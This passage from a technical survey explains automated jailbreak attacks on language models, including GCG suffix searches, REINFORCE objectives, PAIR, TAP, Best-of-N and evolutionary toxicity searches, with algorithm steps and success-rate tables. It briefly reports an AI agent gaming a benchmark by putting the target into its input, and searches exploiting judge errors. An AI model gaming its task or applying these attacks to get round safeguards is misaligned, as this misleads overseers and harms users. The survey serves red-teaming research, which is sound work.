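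The two objectives can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose input A makes the bakery's assistant produce the target opening 73% of the time, but only 5% of those replies go on to give the recipe, and no other replies contain it. Input B produces the opening 1% of the time, but 40% of all its replies contain the recipe, mostly after other openings. Input A has the better token-forcing loss (0.32 against 4.61), but B has the higher expected score from a judge that makes no mistakes (0.40 against about 0.04).

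No one can add up J(x) over every possible reply, but an attacker can estimate its gradient from a few samples with REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning published in 1992. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Applied to each term of the sum, this gives

∇J(x) = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own replies, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling and scoring some of them. The judge supplies only a score, and the attacker does not need to compute a gradient through the judge or through the choice of tokens. The term log p(y | x) is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed and the whole reply y as the target. REINFORCE still forces tokens, but its targets are replies sampled from the model, each weighted by the judge's score. The attacker still needs the target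 model's weights.

With few samples this estimate is very noisy. Geisler and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting from each reply's score the average score of the other replies. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their weights become 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓, so the search moves towards the harmful reply and away from the rest. But if all four score 0, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. They therefore add, in effect, an imaginary reply with a score of 0.1 to the average. The search then moves away from the replies when all are harmless and towards them when all are fully harmful.

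Random sampling would still waste most of its effort at the start, when almost every reply is a refusal. The attack therefore uses up to four chosen replies at each step:

- a seed, usually the standard affirmative opening with the model's own continuation;
- a random reply, sampled at low temperature;
- the greedy reply, which stands for the model's most typical behaviour;
- the most likely harmful reply found so far, once there is one.

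If the attacker keeps only the affirmative opening and gives it a score of 1, the method reduces to ordinary token forcing.

In one run on Llama 3, the randomly sampled reply was harmful at step 7, and the attack stored it as a target. By step 17 the greedy reply was harmful too. The loss on the standard opening fell at first and then rose, which means the search had found another way to produce a harmful answer and was no longer optimising for that opening.

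### Results of the REINFORCE attack

Geisler and colleagues added the new objective to two existing search methods and left the methods' other settings largely unchanged. The methods were greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes one token of the input at a time, and a version of PGD adapted to text. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set that comes with its own judge models, and scored one greedy reply per request. The table shows attack success rates.

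| Target model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The success rate rose in all ten comparisons, although only slightly for PGD on Llama 2. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded about one-third of the time with the fixed opening and nearly three-quarters of the time with a better objective, so a tester who used only the fixed opening would have overestimated the model's robustness.

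On the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the seeds were harmful replies from earlier successful attacks on the unprotected model. The abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests for which such a reply existed, so the two percentages have different denominators. The protected model also tended to stutter late in its replies, so those answers may have been less useful.

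In further tests on Llama 3, the gain came mainly from storing a harmful answer that the model had already given and from checking the model's most typical reply. Adding a random reply to the fixed opening barely changed the success rate, from 35% to 36%, and extending the opening to a longer reply left it at 34%. Adding the stored harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

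The new objective also helped most in choosing among candidate inputs. Even when the researchers proposed token changes at random instead of using gradients, the attack beat standard GCG by a large margin if it selected the best candidate by the new objective.

An attack can succeed more often without making the answers more harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the harmfulness of replies as GCG progressed and found that the attack mainly made refusals rarer, while compliant replies stayed about as harmful as before. The researchers had expected this from the affirmative objective, which gives no reward for improving an answer that already complies, but they saw very similar curves with the REINFORCE version. One possible reason is that the HarmBench judges almost always give scores close to 0 or 1, so once a reply scores near 1, the search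 gains little by making it more harmful. Geisler and colleagues had noticed the same lack of intermediate scores early in a reply, and had the judge also score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens to give the search more guidance.

### When the search exploits the judge

Every judge makes mistakes, so an attack that optimises a judge's score at each of 500 steps can drift towards replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. At the bakery, the search could settle on inputs that draw out invented recipes, if the judge accepts them. Token forcing doesn't have this risk.

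Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's faults affect their objective, but they saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. The risk is greater for their GCG results, because they used the same HarmBench judge to guide the search and to count successes. For PGD, they used a smaller judge to guide the search and the larger one to count successes. With PGD, the new objective still improved on the fixed opening for all five models, by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for GCG. This is some evidence that the gains are real, but it isn't conclusive, because both judges come from HarmBench and may make the same mistakes.

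*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* trains a prompt-writing model on one judge's scores, then checks the results with a second judge and human readers. A tester who optimises against one judge needs at least an independent judge to count the successes, and preferably people to read a sample of the replies.

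## Searching for tokens with gradients

Given an objective, attackers need an input that scores well on it. Many automated attacks keep the request unchanged and search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens to add after it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes, which is too many to try. Most methods therefore start from an arbitrary suffix and improve it one token at a time. But each step has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, and scoring each one takes a pass through the model. A white-box attacker can use gradients to choose which swaps to score.

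### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients describe small changes, and a token can't change by a small amount. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got round this by writing each input symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. The entry for the current symbol is 1 and all the others are 0. The model's calculations would also work with other numbers, so the attacker can compute how the loss L would respond to a small change in any entry. Swapping token a for token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1, which gives the estimate

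change in L ≈ g(b) − g(a),

where g(a) and g(b) are the gradients for the two entries. One pass forward through the model and one backward supply these numbers for every token at every position, so the attacker can rank all 640,000 swaps at once.

Suppose a suffix contains the token "the", with a gradient of 0.3, and the gradient for "oven" at the same position is −0.9. The estimated effect of the swap is −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2, a large improvement for an attacker who wants a low loss. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two tokens. The true change might be −0.2, or the loss might rise. Later methods therefore use gradients only to shortlist swaps, then compute the exact loss for each.

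Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped, inserted and deleted single characters in news articles to attack a classifier that sorted the articles by topic. The attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Swapping whole words was much harder, because the new word had to preserve the meaning. With one or two swaps, the attack succeeded on only 2% of film reviews. An attack on harmlessness doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text it changes.

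In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the method to find a single string that works on many inputs. They started with a string such as "the the the", averaged the gradients over a batch of inputs, and shortlisted the most promising tokens for each position. They then worked through the positions from left to right, keeping the few strings with the lowest loss at each one.

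One of their targets was the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make such statements likely. They read 100 of the resulting samples and found an explicitly racist statement in 63. One of the six tokens named a racial group, but that token alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples, so most of the effect came from the combination. The same six tokens produced explicit racism 58% of the time in a GPT-2 model three times as large. However, GPT-2 had no harmlessness training, so the attack did not have to overcome refusals.

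### Two ways to improve the search

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, which adjusts a table of probabilities instead of swapping tokens during the search. The table has a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token. During the search, the model receives a blend of tokens at each position, perhaps 70% "butter" and 30% "oven". Blends can change in small steps, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and pushes each blend towards a single token. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens from the table. The resulting text may have a high loss even if the blend had a low one, so Guo and colleagues drew several samples and tested each. They built GBDA to attack classifiers, and it cut BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%.

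*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which uses only real tokens and updates one position at a time. HotFlip computes the gradient at the current token, which is a poor guide to tokens with very different representations. ARCA instead ranks candidates using the average of the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, then computes the exact score for the top-ranked candidates and keeps the best.

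Jones and colleagues tested the search by choosing toxic phrases from online comments and looking for prompts that made GPT-2 produce them exactly. Among the three-token phrases that at least one method elicited, ARCA had an average success rate of 58%, compared with 4% for GBDA and 29% for AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that resembles ARCA but uses only the gradient at the current token.

ARCA can also choose the prompt and the output together, guided by a toxicity score. When the researchers used a neural classifier for that score, the search exploited the classifier's errors by finding non-toxic text that scored as toxic. They switched to a cruder score that rated each token separately.

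### The toxicity experiment of 2023

Carlini and colleagues tested both methods on chat models. Neither method had been tested before on a model trained to be harmless. They took harmless conversations from a public dataset and used the attack to insert at most 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The table shows how often the model produced the chosen toxic text.

| Target model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
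|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or harmlessness training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (tuned to avoid toxic output) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Position mattered a great deal for LLaMA but hardly at all for Vicuna. A few of the successes were doubtful because the model swore and then apologised or said it was joking. Because these searches had also failed on problems with known solutions, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed against models like Vicuna.

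### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues published such a search a month later. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) minimises the token-forcing loss. In the standard set-up the suffix has 20 tokens, and the search repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient for every vocabulary token at each of the 20 positions.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
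3. Make 512 copies of the suffix, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss for each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

Suppose, in a harmless example with smaller numbers, that the target opening is "The recipe is" and the current suffix gives it a probability of 1%, or a loss of 4.61. At the next step, four candidates have losses of 4.9, 4.5, 3.9 and 5.2. The search keeps the third, which doubles the probability to 2%. If all four losses had been above 4.61, the search would still have moved to the candidate with the lowest loss. The loss can therefore rise between steps, so attackers usually save the best suffix found during the run.

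GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in step 3. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this change greatly improved results on their hardest task, making a model output exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. GBDA failed on every string.

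The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG was smaller when any reply that attempted the harmful request counted as a success, with AutoPrompt reaching 95% on Vicuna and GCG 99%. AutoPrompt was three years old by then, so a better search can't fully explain why Vicuna went from resisting attacks to almost always failing. The task had also changed. Carlini and colleagues had tried to draw abuse out of polite conversations, while Zou and colleagues started from a harmful request and needed the model to agree to it.

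### One suffix for many requests and models

Running the search again for every request takes a lot of computing time, so Zou and colleagues adapted GCG to find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. The search adds up the gradients and the losses over several requests, after scaling down large gradients so that no single request dominates. It begins with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. To make the suffix work on several models, the search also adds up their losses, which is simple when the models share a vocabulary.

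"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Oddly, suffixes optimised for a single request each succeeded on only 56% of requests with Llama 2. However, the 84% comes from a single suffix, and later work found large differences between runs.

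For the transfer tests, the researchers built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on both Vicuna models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they didn't have, using 388 new requests.

| Target model | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
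|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. The high figures in the last column are for several attempts per request. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail, because the researchers sampled eight replies each time and counted a success if any was harmful. The paper's text gives best results of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, both higher than in its table.

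### Cost, luck and gibberish

A standard GCG run scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, and each candidate needs a pass through the model. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that each step took more than 80 seconds on two A100 graphics processors, or about 12 hours for the full run. Scoring every possible swap at every step would have taken 1,250 times as many passes. The running time is manageable for a few suffixes on a small model, but it limits how many runs a tester can do.

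A single GCG run may not be representative. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran GCG three times against two Llama 2 chat models together, for up to 24 hours per run. Two of the three suffixes produced no harmful replies from either model, even on the requests used in the search.

Extra computing time doesn't always help. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes tests on a version of Llama 3 with a defence against prompt injection. A universal suffix from standard GCG never succeeded, either after 500 steps or with more computing time. With the same extra time, a modified version of GCG found a suffix that worked on the first attempt 75.3% of the time.

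The gibberish in GCG suffixes is also easy to notice, although Zou and colleagues saw fragments that resembled instructions about how to begin the reply. A common measure of how unnatural a text looks is its perplexity,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens and p comes from any language model. If the model gives every token in a question about biscuits a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For a string of unrelated tokens with probabilities of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. A filter could block everything above 1,000 and stop the second text without affecting the first. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) makes the same point about the strings that Wallace and colleagues found, which simple rules can detect.

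An attacker can add perplexity to the objective, as Guo and colleagues did from the start and Jones and colleagues did after ARCA's prompts came out as gibberish. The search then has to find suffixes with both low loss and low perplexity, which rules out many that have only low loss. Whether a tester should accept this restriction depends on the system. A bare model has no filter to evade, so gibberish is a legitimate test of its harmlessness.

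### Do suffixes transfer?

The results of Zou and colleagues suggested that anyone could build a suffix on a small open model and use it against the best commercial ones. Meade and colleagues tested this claim on 13 open models. They used the same groups of source models, built three suffixes for each group, and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate compared with the plain requests. The average rise was zero for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, in either direction.

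The models that resisted had all been trained on human or AI preferences, through RLHF or direct preference optimization. Models trained only to imitate example replies were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

GPT-3.5 may have been a special case because, as Zou and colleagues noted, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well from a model to one that imitates it. Zou and colleagues also found that success on commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then declined, even as the loss on the source models kept falling. The suffix was probably adapting to quirks of the source models. Wallace and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019 with models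 that answer questions about a text. Deleting tokens from a trigger always weakened it on the model it came from, but raised one trigger's success on another model from 49.7% to 72.9%.

More recent work has looked inside the models to explain which suffixes travel. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for every request in a standard set. They first computed each model's refusal direction v, which is its average internal state on harmful requests minus its average state on harmless ones. If a(x) is the internal state at the end of input x, then a suffix s added to request q has a push of

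push = a(q) · v − a(q ‖ s) · v.

A large positive push means that the suffix makes the request look less harmful to the model. Suffixes with a strong push transferred best, both to other requests and to other models. Requests that started with a weak signal along v were also easier to attack. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

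Suffixes found using Llama 3.2, which was hard to break, worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Like the results of Meade and colleagues, this suggests that whether a suffix transfers depends largely on the target's resistance.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the effect to the fixed template tokens just before the reply. A successful suffix dominates the information that reaches these tokens, and more universal suffixes dominate it more strongly. The researchers made suffixes up to five times as universal, with no extra computation, by favouring this dominance during the search. They also at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness, by suppressing the dominance inside the model.

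Transfer to leading commercial models now looks weak. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven other models. About 25–36% of attacks succeeded within the Qwen family, but fewer than 2% did on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate outside the family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ, but the pattern matches what Meade and colleagues found.

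### Better searches written by AI agents

By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 search methods, usually testing them with different models, targets and budgets. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 of them under equal conditions, then describes attempts by AI agents (language models that can write and run code) to improve on them.

In the main comparison, each method searched for a 15-token input that would make a model output ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the task measures only the quality of the search. Each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. For a model with seven billion parameters and such short inputs, that allows roughly 300,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

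Most of the agent runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received the code and results of all 33 methods, wrote a new one, tested it on five targets and used the result to plan the next attempt. It did this 100 times, moving from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 2 and then to Gemma when progress slowed. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that tuned the settings of 25 published methods, with 100 trials for each.

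The table shows the average loss on new random targets. The losses appear to be per-token averages, so a loss of 1.85 corresponds to a probability of about 16% for each target token.

| Method | Average over five models | Llama 2 7B only |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.01 | 12.15 |
| Universal triggers | 8.23 | 8.12 |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 9.51 |
| GCG, usual settings | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 | 3.05 |
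| I-GCG (a 2024 refinement), tuned settings | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Best method written by the agent | 1.85 | 4.49 |

Tuning alone improved GCG by more than a quarter, so a new method that beats GCG with its usual settings may have a better search or just better settings. The agent's methods did better than tuned GCG on average and had the lowest loss on three of the five models. But they did worse than tuned GCG on Llama 2, although the agent had used that model for 44 of its 100 practice attempts. On a small Gemma 2 model, ADC, a published method from 2024, did best with its original settings. No search was best on every model, so a tester with the resources should run several.

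The agent's best method mostly combines existing parts. It builds on ADC, which, like GBDA, blends tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single one. It also uses a way of rescaling gradients from another published attack. GBDA was among the weakest methods in the comparison, but the best method also blends tokens, so GBDA's failures in 2023 came from the details of the method and not from the idea of blending. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as replacing some tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement.

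Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both reached much lower losses when they had access to earlier work. Claude's best loss on the practice targets was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection, and 0.12 when it had the full library. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 6.03 and 1.06. GPT-5.5 also put the target itself into the starting input, which was possible because the input was longer than the target. This lowered the loss without improving the search, so the researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

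Gains on random tokens carried over to a more realistic task. On a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written methods made the model output a chosen harmless word in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned published method succeeded in 82%. A method that ranks low in the comparison can still be a strong jailbreak. The REINFORCE version of GCG, which greatly raised success rates in the tests by Geisler and colleagues, came near the bottom with a loss of 15.97. The researchers had replaced its judge with a count of matching tokens, which removed the part that made it effective against chat models.

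## Prompts written by language models, by random variation and by people

Gradient searches need white-box access. Black-box methods look very different from one another, but nearly all follow the same loop:

1. Propose a prompt.
2. Send it to the target model and collect the reply.
3. Score the reply with a judge.
4. Use the score to decide what to propose next.

The candidate prompts in this loop can come from a language model, a random number generator or a person. The loop uses no gradients, so any judge can supply the score, and the target can be a complete service with filters around the model.

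### Language models that write test questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to test another. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, judged the chatbot's answers. The chatbot had a handwritten introduction to set its manner but had not been trained to refuse, so the results are more informative about ways of searching for faults than about harmlessness training.

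The researchers compared four ways of generating questions:

- **Zero-shot:** Gopher continued a list of questions, with no examples to copy, until it had produced half a million different ones.
- **Few-shot:** The list began with five zero-shot questions, chosen at random but with a strong preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. A question that the judge scored at 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to appear as one scored at 0.5.
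- **Supervised learning:** Gopher trained further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Gopher trained further with a reward that rose with the judge's score. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from its earlier writing.

Only 3.7% of the half a million zero-shot questions drew offensive replies, but that amounted to 18,444 successes. Few-shot generation succeeded more often and produced questions that were about as varied. Supervised learning succeeded about as often as few-shot generation, but with less variety. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty had the highest success rate, at over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept generating versions of one hypothetical question that worked.

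The best method depends on what the tester needs. Reinforcement learning quickly shows that a chatbot can fail, but a developer who wants to repair it needs to know the different ways it fails. Perez and colleagues grouped the successful zero-shot questions by topic and traced some offensive replies to their source. One joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, so a developer could remove it before training the next model.

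### Keeping the attacks varied

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an attacker no reason to look for a second weakness once it has found one. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that repetition no longer paid. For a prompt x and the target's reply y, the attacking model maximises the average of

R(y) − β·D − λ log π(x) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x).

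R(y) is the judge's score, and D measures how far the attacker has drifted from ordinary language. The term −λ log π(x) rewards prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps its output random. The terms Bᵢ(x) reward novelty. One falls when x shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and another falls when x has a similar meaning to theirs.

Suppose an attacker gets the bakery's assistant to reveal part of its recipe with a question about flour. Each rewording of that question earns a smaller novelty reward, which gives the attacker an incentive to try a question about the oven instead. Randomness alone doesn't provide this incentive. Hong and colleagues found that raising the attacker's temperature to 2.0 made its prompts more varied, but still much less varied than novelty rewards made them at a temperature of 0.7.

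They then attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had produced no toxic replies in its developer's own test. A 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model found 196 prompts whose replies the judge rated toxic. However, few readers would call the replies shown in the paper's main text toxic, though the judge gave them toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%. The prompts are innocent questions about subjects such as medicine and sport, and the replies are confused or condescending. One denies that college football is a real activity. An attacker that searches for novel prompts may also be good at finding new ways to make the judge misclassify replies.

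Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, enforce variety with a grid. In their main experiments, the rows are ten categories of risk and the columns are ten styles of attack, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
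2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the target. A judge model compares the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

The judge compares replies rather than scoring them because a numerical score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. The grid also helps the search, since a prompt that works in one cell is often a good starting point for another. The attack was less successful when the researchers generated each prompt from scratch.

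After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% successful against Mistral and Vicuna. The search could fill a cell with any request in its category, including one that the model was fairly likely to answer, so these figures differ from the usual attack success rates, which are measured on fixed requests. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested their method on the 100 fixed requests of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and it found jailbreaks for more of them than an earlier attack called PAIR did.

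### Attackers that revise their prompts

PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, works on one base request at a time. It gives the request to an attacking model and asks it to write a prompt for the target model. If the prompt fails, the attacker receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, explains what to improve and tries again. The attacker's weights don't change, so it learns only from the conversation. The target receives each prompt without the earlier attempts.

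The researchers found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. By default, PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. The attacker's instructions come in three versions, one each for logical argument, appeals to authority and role play.

On JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. GCG succeeded on 56% against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2, using about 256,000 queries per request. The true rates may be higher because the judge, Llama Guard, was deliberately cautious about counting replies as jailbreaks. In a trial against human labels, it missed 47% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies.

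*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns these conversations into a tree, using a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every stored prompt. An evaluator model deletes any that no longer make the base request, such as a question about storing biscuits when that request was for the recipe. TAP sends the rest to the target, keeps the ten prompts with the highest-scoring replies and repeats for up to ten rounds.

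To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The table shows results for 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Deleting off-topic prompts saved queries, as intended. It also raised the success rate, probably because these prompts could otherwise fill all ten places and leave none for useful ones. Branching made a larger difference. The version without branching did far worse, even though the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded.

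TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on GPT-4o (94% to 78%) and on Claude 3 Opus (60% to 24%), although on Claude it used about twice as many queries. Both attacks again had little success on Llama 2. Mehrotra and colleagues list GCG's success rate on Llama 2 as 54%. They credit that figure to Chao and colleagues, whose JailbreakBench test, with different requests and a different judge, gave 2%. Rates from separate papers can therefore differ widely even when the attack and the target have the same names.

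Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better than suffixes. In tests by Chao and colleagues, 27% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of the GCG suffixes.

### Best-of-N: random variation

An attacker can also keep trying random variations of a request, without any learning. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly change the spelling and capitalisation of a request while keeping it readable. They send the altered request, judge the reply and, if the attack failed, start again from the original with new random changes, up to a limit of N attempts. Similar methods work on images, with random changes to fonts and backgrounds, and on speech, with random changes to speed and pitch.

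Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench with up to 10,000 attempts each. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain words succeeded on 0.6% with Claude and none with Gemini. With 100 attempts, the attack already reached 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9. The researchers read every flagged reply themselves, because a judge that grades thousands of attempts has many chances to make a mistake. They counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

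Best-of-N changes the wording of a request at random, and the model also samples its reply at random. To separate the two effects, the researchers sent the unaltered request 500 times. Altering the request raised the success rate to 56% with GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for plain repetition, and to 68% with Claude, 3.5 times the plain rate. But when the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so Best-of-N finds rare replies more than it finds reliable prompts.

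A large number of attempts (N) is meaningful only if the attempts differ. At temperature 0, 500 attempts with a fixed prompt give no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by N and reporting the median across requests. A result near 1 means that nearly every attempt produced a new reply.

Hughes and colleagues also found a pattern in how success grows with N. Their data roughly fitted the power law

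−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants estimated for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the law, finding that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. The forecasts may still be useful over a tenfold range, but there is less reason to trust them far beyond it.

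### Evolving prompts towards toxic replies

Evolutionary search also makes random changes, but it builds on the prompts that worked best. Each prompt has a fitness score, and the search produces new prompts by altering high-scoring ones (mutation) or combining them (crossover). Several recent studies use the toxicity of the target's reply as the fitness score.

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, which starts with a question that might provoke a toxic reply. A second language model rewrites the question in five ways, each aimed at a different kind of offence, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the target model's replies. In one version, the rewriting model is also given the toxicity of the reply to the previous prompt, as a rough indication of how much it still has to increase.

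*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) maintains a population of prompts and uses Perspective API to score each one by the toxicity of the reply it produces. Early versions kept the population at a fixed size, but it soon filled with prompts on a single topic and failed to find toxic replies. The final version lets the population grow and sorts prompts by how they compare with the best score so far. By default, prompts within 30% of the best score are elite, and those at or below 3% of it are removed. If the best score is 0.5, prompts scoring 0.35 or more are elite and those scoring 0.015 or less are removed. Prompts on a second topic can then survive even when prompts on another topic score higher.

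The search also adjusts how it chooses parents. It normally picks one elite prompt and one ordinary one. If the best score hasn't improved over five generations, it adds another ordinary prompt to bring in new material. If the average score is falling, it adds another elite prompt instead.

Small changes to a prompt, such as replacing a word, inserting a negation or translating it into Hindi and back, were the most dependable and tended to raise toxicity steadily. Rewriting the whole prompt gave erratic results and provoked more refusals. When Shelar and Desell tried the best prompts from Llama 3.1 8B on other models, the toxicity of the replies fell by about half for most models.

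*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) does more to protect variety. Its method, ToxSearch-S, groups similar prompts into species and considers the species when choosing parents. It also multiplies a refusal's score by 0.85. A refusal that repeats offensive words from the prompt can score as toxic, and the penalty makes the search less likely to build on it.

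A toxicity score limits what these searches can find because it measures how rude a reply is. A polite explanation of something dangerous would score close to zero. ToxSearch also scores each prompt on a single reply, so some of its highest-scoring prompts may be the result of a lucky sample, as in Best-of-N.

### What people find

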